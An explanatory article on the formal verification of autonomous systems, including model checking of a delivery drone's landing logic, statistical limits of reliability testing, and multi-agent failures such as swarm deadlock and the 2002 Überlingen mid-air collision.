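# Formal verification of autonomous systems in satellites, unmanned aircraft and health care

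## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to check whether a system, or a mathematical description of it, meets a written requirement. Dennis and Fisher note in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that regulators often demand it for safety-critical aircraft systems. Developers of autonomous systems seldom use it because it is difficult and slow. The case for using it grows as machines take over decisions that people used to make. People cannot steer a planetary rover by hand because signals take too long to reach it. One pilot can perhaps fly one unmanned aircraft that stays in sight, but not two hundred at once. In health care, engineers are building robots that help people dress, which puts a moving robot arm in contact with a person's body.

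An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions within set bounds, without a person directing each one. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe people setting the goal and the system deciding how to achieve it. They consider a robot on an assembly line automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated its software, because the factory controls everything the robot can encounter and engineers can predict each of its decisions.

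Dennis and Fisher also distinguish autonomous systems from adaptive ones. A legged robot that takes shorter steps on ice is adaptive because feedback from the ground adjusts its gait. It becomes autonomous only if it can also leave its path to examine something of interest. They concede that the distinction is often hard to make. Many real systems also share control with a person. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from level 0, where a human does the whole task, to level 5, full autonomy. At one intermediate level, the system picks an action and carries it out unless the human objects.

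The agent is the part of the system that takes in information and chooses actions. Each member of a group is also called an agent, so a fleet of drones in the same airspace is a multi-agent system, in which several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Verifying an autonomous system means checking whether it meets its specification, a precise, checkable statement of what it must or must not do. Validation is the separate task of checking whether the specification captures what people actually need. Testing and simulation are forms of verification, but formal verification, as Dennis and Fisher describe it, aims either to demonstrate that the system satisfies its specification or to find a counterexample, an execution that violates it.

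Writing the specification is a large part of verification. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, started from 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people dress, all drawn from an analysis of what could go wrong. They rewrote them with FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English and generates logical formulas from it. Some requirements fitted easily, such as the rule that the robot must stop moving immediately if it loses track of the user. Others contained words that no program can check. "Timely" became five ticks of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Several requirements turned out to describe the same behaviour, which left 117 distinct ones. The team spent about ten hours over ten weeks asking a specialist in robot-assisted dressing what the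 original requirements meant.

The 30-second limit came from that specialist's experience of laboratory trials. A proof can establish that the robot responds within that limit, but validation is needed to judge whether 30 seconds is soon enough for a frightened patient with one arm in a sleeve.

### Always and eventually

Most specifications of behaviour over time are either safety or liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone entering an airport's airspace. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a parcel arriving. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, expresses both with two operators. "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later moment of a run, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment. A safety property typically has the form "always not crashed",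 and a simple liveness property has the form "eventually delivered". The operators can also be nested, so "always eventually in contact" requires that, however long the system has been running, it will be in contact again.

A finite recording can prove that a drone violated a safety property, for example by showing a crash, but it can't prove that the drone violated a liveness property such as "the parcel is eventually delivered", because the parcel might still arrive after the recording ends. Only an endless run in which the parcel never arrives violates that property. Adding a deadline, as in "delivered within an hour", makes it a safety property, because a recording of the first hour can show a violation. Engineers tend to want requirements that can be checked this way. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 70.1% of the 117 dressing requirements demanded either an immediate response or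 that one thing happen before another.

### A drone with a low battery

Take a delivery drone whose decision-making software has five states: idle, flying, battery low, waiting for clearance and landed. The requirement is that whenever the battery is low, the drone eventually lands. In temporal logic it reads:

always (battery low → eventually landed)

The arrow means "implies". The model, the mathematical description the proof is about, consists of the five states and the moves between them. The middle column below gives the original rules.

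| State | Possible next state, original rules | Possible next state, with a limit on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Flying | Flying |
| Flying | Flying, or battery low | Flying, or battery low |
| Battery low | Waiting | First wait |
| Waiting for clearance | Waiting, or landed | First wait: second wait, or landed. Second wait: third wait, or landed. Third wait: landed |
| Landed | Idle | Idle |

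A program can search this model completely. Starting from idle, it follows every move until it finds no new states, which here gives five states and seven moves. It then checks whether any run passes through "battery low" and never afterwards reaches "landed". An endless run through a finite number of states must return to a state it has already visited, so the program removes "landed" from the map, starts at "battery low", and looks for a loop.

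There is one. "Battery low" leads to "waiting", and "waiting" leads back to itself. The program returns the counterexample: idle, flying, battery low, waiting, waiting, waiting, and so on for ever. Each rule looks sensible alone, but nothing in the model obliges the control tower to answer. (The model also lets the drone stay in "flying" for ever. That run is harmless, since the battery never runs low in it and the requirement never comes into force.)

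Suppose the rule instead has the drone land at a reserved emergency site without clearance after three unsuccessful waits. The software now has to count the waits, so three waiting states replace the single one and the model grows to seven states. With "landed" deleted, the moves from "battery low" pass through the three waits and stop. No loop remains, so the requirement holds on every run, and the drone lands at most four moves after the battery warning.

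The repair creates a conflict if the aviation authority also insists that the drone never land without clearance. The new rules violate this safety property, which the original rules satisfied. No rule can satisfy both requirements as long as the tower may stay silent. FRET checks for such conflicts with an analysis called realisability checking, which determines whether any system could meet all the requirements, whatever its surroundings do. The engineer might instead keep the original rules and assume that the tower always answers eventually. Both properties then hold, but the proof covers only flights near towers that do answer.

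The model also leaves out time, wind and the possibility of an empty battery. Leaving out detail to make a model small enough to analyse is called abstraction. Because this model has no clock, "eventually landed" sets no time limit. If the drone must land within ten minutes, the specification has to include that limit and the model has to represent time.

### Four ways of checking

The search just described, called model checking, automatically explores all of a model's possible behaviours for violations of the specification. It needs little human guidance once the model exists, and it produces a counterexample that an engineer can read. Its great weakness is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets larger. Ten independent drones with five states each have 5¹⁰ joint states, nearly ten million, and every further drone multiplies the number by five. *Formal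 Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of a domestic robot in which checking each safety property took about ten gigabytes of memory. Abstraction helps a good deal, as do encodings that handle many states in a single step. Both have to preserve soundness, meaning that whatever the method reports as proved is true of the model.

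Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps that a computer checks, often with a person supplying the main ideas. It can cover infinitely many states at once, which a search through individual cases cannot. Suppose the drone flies straight at a wall, at distance d and speed v, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so consider the quantity v² − 2bd. While the drone brakes, v falls at rate b and d falls at rate v. The quantity therefore changes at the rate −2vb + 2bv, which is zero. If the quantity is zero or negative when braking begins, it stays so until the drone stops, which means d cannot become negative and the drone never passes through the wall. The proof holds for every speed and distance. A certificate is a function, such as v² − 2bd, whose proved properties guarantee safe behaviour.

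Luckcuck and colleagues describe a much more advanced use of the same style of argument, in which researchers used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to prove that a ground robot avoids both stationary and moving obstacles. Later versions allowed for imperfect sensors and added proofs that the robot makes progress. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute the method's limited use to tools that are hard to master.

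Many requirements cannot hold with certainty, because sensors miss things and parts wear out. Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities to the moves of a model and computes the chance that a property holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives sample properties such as a mean time to failure of at least 200 hours, or a probability of at most 0.02 that a server takes more than a second to respond. In the original drone model, suppose that the tower grants clearance with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of earlier steps. The chance that the drone is still waiting after three steps is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The endless wait that made the first design fail is still a path through the model, but its probability is zero. The one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the 0.9, which someone has to measure.

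A Markov decision process combines chance with free choices by an operator, a scheduler or an adversary, and the checker computes the worst case over all of those choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report uses in pacemaker design and satellite reliability. They also describe a shift in recent years from checking a finished controller to generating one from its specification, which is called synthesis.

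Runtime monitoring uses a small program, called a monitor, to compare the events of a running system with the specification. The monitor needs no complete model of the world and is usually far simpler than the system it watches, but it cannot guarantee anything in advance. It is also poorly suited to liveness properties that set no deadline. An hour into the drone's wait, a monitor for "eventually lands" can report only that the drone has not landed yet. One monitoring tool that Luckcuck and colleagues describe therefore distinguishes final verdicts from provisional ones.

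To be safe, a system must also respond appropriately to the violations it detects. Leahy and colleagues describe a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. A monitor can detect this, but it cannot decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Some designs add a backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects a violation.

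### Which proof for which layer

The drone example covered only decision-making, but a whole system usually has several layers. The lowest is the hardware, which includes the battery, motors and airframe. Sensing turns voltages and camera images into facts such as "battery low". Decision-making picks the next action, and motion control turns an action such as "land" into a stream of motor commands. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous physical motion is called a hybrid system. A controller and the thing it controls affect each other over time, and engineers who analyse the two together are analysing the closed loop.

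*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) explains that engineers traditionally tried to verify the whole system at once with hybrid automata, which are state machines with equations of motion inside each state. Such models scale poorly as the decisions grow more complex. Programmers had already begun to put the logical decisions into a separate component, and Dennis and colleagues based their verification on the same division. They model-check the decision-making program itself, analyse the continuous part separately, and combine the two results. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) divides the decision-making part further, into decisions that follow rules and decisions that rest on principles such as ethics, with a layer of fast reactions beneath them.

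Each layer suits a different verification method. Decision-making has discrete states, so model checking fits it well. For motion control, where speeds and distances vary continuously, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a specialist workshop, recommends theorem proving for hybrid systems. Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails, so probabilistic models suit it. Sensing is harder to verify. Farrell and colleagues call for new specification languages because existing ones do not capture what it means for a computer-vision system to be correct. Much sensing also now runs on neural networks, which need their own verification methods.

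Proofs about separate components have to be combined, usually by specifying what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The drone's decision-making assumes that the "battery low" signal arrives while enough charge remains to land, and it guarantees that a command to land follows within four moves. Motion control assumes a command to land and guarantees a descent. If each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption, the proofs together show that the drone will land when its battery runs low. If the battery sensor sticks at full, the assumption about the signal fails, and the drone crashes even though the proof about its decision-making is still valid.

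Farrell and colleagues check each of a rover's four components with a technique that suits it, and link the components through assumptions and guarantees written in first-order logic. They treat the wider problem as open, because there is no settled way to combine results from different techniques into one measure of confidence, or to be sure that two techniques applied to the same system have verified the same property.

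### What researchers use

Model checking dominates the published research. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to robots able to move through air, space or water, or over ground. They could count a paper under more than one method.

| Method | Papers, out of 181 |
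|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification (monitoring) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Specification only | 6 |
| Combination of several formal methods | 31 |

The usual approach resembles the drone example. In 117 papers the system was modelled as a set of states and transitions, and in 90 the properties were written in temporal logic. Another 21 used temporal logic with probabilities. Runtime verification was rare at first but has grown substantially since 2013. Theorem proving has also become more common in recent years, possibly because state explosion leads researchers to supplement model checking.

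The earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues covered 63 papers and found model checking in 32 of them, with theorem proving and runtime monitoring in three each. The share of papers that combine methods was 13% in that survey and 17% in the newer one, but Azaiez and colleagues warn that the two are difficult to compare because they searched different sources with different terms. Their own search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so they may have undercounted other methods. Model checking's lead over the other two is too wide to be explained by the search terms, though a lead in publications is weak evidence of what manufacturers do. Only 31 of the newer survey's 181 papers involved verifying a machine-learning or similar component, and the yearly number of such papers peaked at six, in 2024.

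## Why is testing not enough?

Testing a system means running it, or a simulation of it, and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers test satellites, aircraft and medical devices at length, and find and repair many faults that way. But when no one can step in, they also need to show that the faults they missed will almost never matter, which is much harder to do by testing.

### When nobody checks each action

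A human supervisor can catch errors that the designers did not foresee. A pilot who notices an aircraft drifting, for example, can take over before anyone knows why. Without a supervisor, the system must handle such errors itself. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) lists detecting and compensating for faults without human help as a requirement for fully autonomous missions.

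Signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, so people cannot steer a rover there by hand. Near Earth the delay is negligible, but contact is brief. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite launched in January 2025, passes over its operators for at most about 12 minutes at a time (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, *LeLaR*, 2025).

Djebko and colleagues trained a neural network entirely in simulation and then flew it on the satellite InnoCube. The network turns the satellite by changing the speed of small flywheels, called reaction wheels. According to IT Home's *The world's first AI satellite attitude control in orbit verification* (2025), it carried out a manoeuvre within nine minutes on 30 October 2025. A separate program checked for anomalies and could switch the network off. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground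 Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that steered Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, inside the International Space Station. The mining company AstroForge plans a much more autonomous mission. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft is meant to receive no commands from the ground after separation.

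These flights are still exceptions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers on spacecraft control and planning systems that learn by trial and error. They found that the evidence comes mostly from simulation.

Unmanned aircraft face a similar problem once they leave the operator's sight. The operator then knows only what the aircraft transmits, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres during a ten-second loss of signal. Flights beyond the operator's sight are becoming more common. In June 2025 Walmart and the drone company Wing announced they would extend drone delivery to 100 more American stores. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules to allow flights beyond the operator's sight routinely, without the individual waivers or exemptions that companies had needed.

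In medicine the difficulty is usually speed. An automated insulin pump may adjust its dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and no nurse or patient could approve each change. Surgical robots have gained autonomy more slowly. In 2020 *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* left remote surgical robots out of its case studies because they had too little autonomy. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs, outside the body and without a surgeon intervening.

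### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, however long it has already run. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers do not know λ, but they can work out which values would make a clean record surprising. If they set the chance at 5%, then

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can claim a rate of no more than about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The claim means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019).

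The table turns the formula round and gives the failure-free time that each claim requires.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running non-stop | 1,000 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
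| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours as the usual figure for civil airliners, though the rule excluded software faults. The limit is this strict because it has to protect a whole fleet. Even at that rate, they put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

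Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by calculating how long testers would wait to see a failure. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

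Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. If an observer has no prior information and a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours, so it must first run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

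Strong prior evidence can shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an approach that starts from a limited claim, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and computes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the mileage needed for a self-driving car to a feasible level. But the testers must have good grounds for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that testers who want to claim a median life of a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed the claim beforehand.

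Many autonomous systems don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If surgeons made a certain serious error in one operation in a hundred, a test of 300 robot operations without that error would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot was no worse.

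### What a software change does to the evidence

The hours in the table must all come from the same version of the software. If a drone fails in its 900th hour and a programmer repairs the fault, the repaired program starts again from zero hours. Most repairs are improvements, but a repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the system. They see no way to become confident through testing that the new version is even as reliable as the old one, except to run it for a long time without a failure. An update that adds a feature raises the same doubt.

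Test hours from an earlier version of the software may still be useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. One of these methods assumes that the change was an improvement, which testers need to establish by other means.

A program's reliability improves more slowly as programmers remove its faults, because frequent faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the accumulated test time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended another program's trend to predict when it would reach their target of one failure per ten billion hours. The programmers would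 have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem either, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Three teams can write separate versions of a program, and the system can use the majority output, so that it fails only if two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would allow.

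### What simulation adds

Computers can simulate flights faster than real time, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. Running at 100 times real speed, 10,000 simulators would complete three billion flight hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has eased the shortage of test hours since their original paper. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the program that judges each run, called a test oracle, recognises every failure.

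Testing can miss failures that occur only when events happen in a rare order. If two programs on a spacecraft each take ten steps, and the computer can interleave the steps freely, there are 184,756 possible orders. If only one order makes the programs block each other (a deadlock), and all orders are equally likely, testers need about 550,000 random runs for a 95% chance of encountering it. With three such programs, the number of orders rises to more than 5.5 trillion. In practice the orders are not equally likely, and a computer on the ground with slightly different timing may never produce the one that causes the deadlock. NASA's Remote Agent software deadlocked in space in 1999 through an ordering that ground tests had missed. A model checker can search the programs' joint states instead of trying each order separately. If the next step depends only on how many steps each program has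 completed, two programs have 11 × 11 = 121 joint states.

A simulator also contains only the situations its designers thought to include. Engineers know what a healthy component should do, but they have to imagine how it might break. An unsupervised system most needs tests of abnormal behaviour, but these are harder to produce. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, cite research on fault-diagnosis software which found that test procedures and expected results were easier to obtain for normal behaviour than for abnormal behaviour.

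Errors in the simulator are worse than gaps, because they recur in every run and do not average out. Shortly before InnoCube's launch, its engineers learned that the satellite might measure and control its reaction wheels inaccurately at speeds below 350 revolutions per minute. A simulator that modelled the wheels as perfect would not have revealed this, however many manoeuvres it ran. Djebko and colleagues guarded against other errors by varying the simulated satellite during training, for instance changing its resistance to rotation by up to 15% about each axis. This protects against errors whose nature and rough size the engineers can guess. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that there is still no rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a measure of risk.

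### The case for testing

None of this makes proof a substitute for testing. A proof is about a description of the system, while a test in the field exercises the actual sensors, motors and compiled code. It can therefore expose a false assumption that the designers built into both their model and their simulator. The first tests of InnoCube's controller in orbit showed that the part of the network driving the wheels performed well enough without a second part that used magnetic coils. The team trained the wheel part further and flew it alone. (The early flights thereby became evidence about a different network.)

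Testers can also look for failures deliberately. Suppose a strong gust coincides with a sensor dropout on one drone flight in a million, and the drone crashes in a tenth of those cases. Testers who fly under random conditions need about 30 million flights for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. If they create the gust and the dropout together every time, they need 29. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in simulation, then gives each failure less weight so that testers can still estimate the true rate. Testers must know how common the conditions are in real flights, and they must have thought of the combination.

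Finding more faults does not always make a system much safer. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues, citing the same researcher, put the share at over 60%. A targeted search that found only such rare faults would improve safety less than random testing that found a few frequent ones. According to their analysis, neither approach is always better, and the choice depends on how failures are distributed across the situations the system will encounter.

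Real operation can support modest claims about the near future. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet with 19,000 failure-free hours has a 95% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure, provided that neither the software nor the conditions change. An operator could therefore expand a service in stages, with little risk at each one. But the operator has to keep detailed records. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the logs record the monitor's failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce a dangerously optimistic result.

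Operation, or random testing that closely resembles it, is the right way to estimate how often a system fails, down to the rates that a fleet can demonstrate between software updates. Targeted tests and simulation are better for finding faults to repair. Proof suits claims that something never happens in a model, such as that no order of messages can leave two programs waiting for each other forever. A proof may also justify confidence in a system before testing, which reduces the amount of testing needed, though Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They expected a combination of evidence to support somewhat stronger claims than any single kind, but still well short of one failure per billion hours for complex software.

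Designers can respond by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

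## What can go wrong when several agents interact?

A group of agents can behave badly even when every member follows its own rules. Engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from interaction and is hard to predict from the members' rules. Emergent behaviour is often the reason for using a group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm of robots that runs a public cloakroom. The overall flow of jackets, which nobody programs, comes from many robots searching, carrying and avoiding obstacles at once, and a traffic jam can arise in the same way.

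Each robot has data only about its surroundings. The cloakroom robots exchange data over at most five metres, so a robot at one end of a large room has no information about a jam at the other. Small differences in timing also matter. If one robot reaches a gap just after another, it will wait, but if they arrive together, both may enter. Every move also changes the situation for the other robots, since a robot that steps aside for one neighbour may block the next.

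The requirements therefore have to describe the group as well as its members. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) requires that no robot enter the area in front of the fire exit, that at most one be in the buffer zone around it, and that fewer than 10% stand still outside the delivery area. A robot that wanders in search of jackets and avoids obstacles can follow all its own rules and still block the exit. The international robot safety standards reviewed in the 2023 paper apply to individual robots and do not cover hazards of the swarm.

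### Robots that block each other

In a deadlock, each agent is waiting for another or obstructing it, so none can proceed. The programs on NASA's Remote Agent deadlocked while waiting for each other, and robots can also deadlock by physically blocking each other.

In 2014 Gauci and colleagues published a simple algorithm for gathering robots into a cluster. Each robot has two wheels, no memory, and a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. If the sensor detects nothing, both wheels turn backwards, the right one faster, so the robot reverses in a circle with a radius of 14.45 centimetres. If the sensor detects a robot, the wheels turn in opposite directions and the robot spins on the spot. Each time a robot detects another, the centre of its circle shifts towards that robot, so the two move closer together.

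Gauci and colleagues proved that two robots following this rule always meet. In *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) proved that every group of more than three robots has a starting arrangement from which it never gathers. Earlier experiments and simulations, in which larger groups did gather, had suggested that the rule worked for any number of robots.

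The arrangement is a row of robots in pairs, with a small gap between pairs. The two robots in each pair stand back to back and touch. Every sensor points away from the row, so no robot ever detects another. A robot that detects nothing tries to reverse, so the robots in each pair hold each other in place and nothing moves. If the number of robots is odd, one pair becomes a group of three, facing outwards at equal angles.

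Real robots have not got stuck in this way, because the forces have to balance exactly, and slipping wheels and jostling are enough to free the robots. Daymude and colleagues tested the effect of such disturbances by simulating groups of 10 to 100 robots and pushing each one at random. Pushes of up to 5 newtons hardly changed the time they took to gather, but above 20 newtons, many groups failed to gather within the 300-second limit. The danger for real robots of this kind is therefore small, but their protection comes from imperfections that the designers did not intend for that purpose, and robots with better grip would have less of it.

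Agents can also keep moving without making progress, which is called livelock. The roboticist Aaron Becker suspected that robots starting in a symmetrical ring would circle forever without gathering, but this did not happen in simulations. Small groups did touch and separate endlessly, but they stayed close to the tightest possible cluster.

### When the group grows

Gauci's rule has been proved to work for two robots but fails for some arrangements of four, so an exhaustive check of two robots would have found nothing wrong. This matters in practice because state explosion pushes researchers towards small groups. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a study that used temporal logic to analyse a swarm of only two or three robots. Their own cloakroom trials used five robots, although they intend the system for events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

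Adding one robot to a swarm can allow it to split permanently. Suppose each robot turns back whenever it detects fewer than five others, and otherwise carries on. If eleven robots split into two groups, the smaller group has at most five members, so each of them detects at most four others and turns back. But twelve robots can split into two groups of six, in which every robot detects five others, so none turns back and the groups can keep drifting apart. The alpha algorithm, a much-studied rule for keeping swarms together, also relies on a threshold number of neighbours.

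Crowding can also cause failures. Forty robots may block a corridor that ten can share easily. Any claim about a group must therefore include the number of agents and the space they share.

### Dodging into each other

Two aircraft trying to avoid each other may both climb or both descend, and so remain at risk of colliding. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both units pick the same direction, their fixed radio addresses determine which has priority.

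On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet. The times below come from the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
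| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew comply | Crew start to descend; TCAS: "climb" |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The investigators found that both TCAS units had worked as designed, and that their first advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. The two remedies failed in combination, but this was only partly a case of correct agents forming a faulty group. The controller was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late, and the international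 rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its advice, telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was descending. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, explains why it did not always do so. The software assumed that the pilots of its own aircraft would comply, so it kept advice that would have worked if they had. This was a bad assumption, as radar recordings from the Boston area showed that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), the older software also would not reverse its advice while the two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

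Zeitlin and colleagues report 12 known incidents of this type. They estimated from two events at one airline that the flaw would cause a mid-air collision in Europe about once every four years. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events, and the 95% range for how often the situation arises corresponds to between about one collision a year and one every 30 years.

The correction makes TCAS measure whether its own aircraft is complying, and stop assuming compliance if it isn't. It also allows reversals when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, had developed an earlier form of this change before the accident. In a later analysis, it found that with the change TCAS would have issued a reversal at Überlingen, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed it. In simulations of the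 encounters that expose the flaw, the correction reduced near-collisions by 46%. It became part of version 7.1. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012) reports that this version was compulsory in European Union airspace from March 2012 for new aircraft and from December 2015 for older ones.

TCAS makes flying much safer overall. In one simulation of European traffic, near-collisions fell to 2% of their previous number if both crews responded normally, but only to about 20% if one crew ignored the advice, even with the correction. Zeitlin and colleagues also found that TCAS caused near-collisions roughly 40 times more often when the other aircraft did not respond.

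Satellite operators have fewer rules for coordinating with each other. In August 2019 the US Air Force warned that a European wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, might hit the internet satellite Starlink 44. The European Space Agency (ESA) contacted the Starlink team on 28 August and learned that they planned no action. The next evening the estimated risk passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for moving a satellite. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, later said a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing messages about the increase. According to EEAS's *SOS SOS SOS* (2019), ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters three times on 2 September, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

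Only ESA's satellite, Aeolus, moved, so the two satellites did not steer into each other. But ESA could plan a safe path only because it expected SpaceX's Starlink 44 to stay on course. If SpaceX had seen the later collision warnings and moved its satellite without telling ESA, both operators would have relied on outdated positions. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, told ROOM (2019) that operators were negotiating by email without traffic rules, and that this would not be viable as the number of satellites grew.

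### One manoeuvre leads to another

An aircraft that avoids one neighbour may move into the path of another. In older versions of TCAS, the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that a pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots misunderstood it. EUROCONTROL reports that the instruction contributed to aircraft flying past the height at which they should have levelled off, and that this set off avoidance advice in other aircraft. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off", which FlightGlobal describes as simpler and less likely to be misunderstood.

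That chain had one link. How far a chain can run depends on how many new conflicts each manoeuvre creates. If the average is R, and R is below 1, one manoeuvre leads to this many in total:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.45 the total averages 1.8 manoeuvres, and at R = 0.9 it averages 10. If R rises in proportion to traffic density, doubling the traffic can therefore increase the average more than fivefold. At R = 1 or above, the average is infinite. The formula ignores coordination, which can reduce R, and assumes that each manoeuvre takes place in similar traffic. Even so, it shows why a rule that works well in light traffic may fail abruptly as traffic increases.

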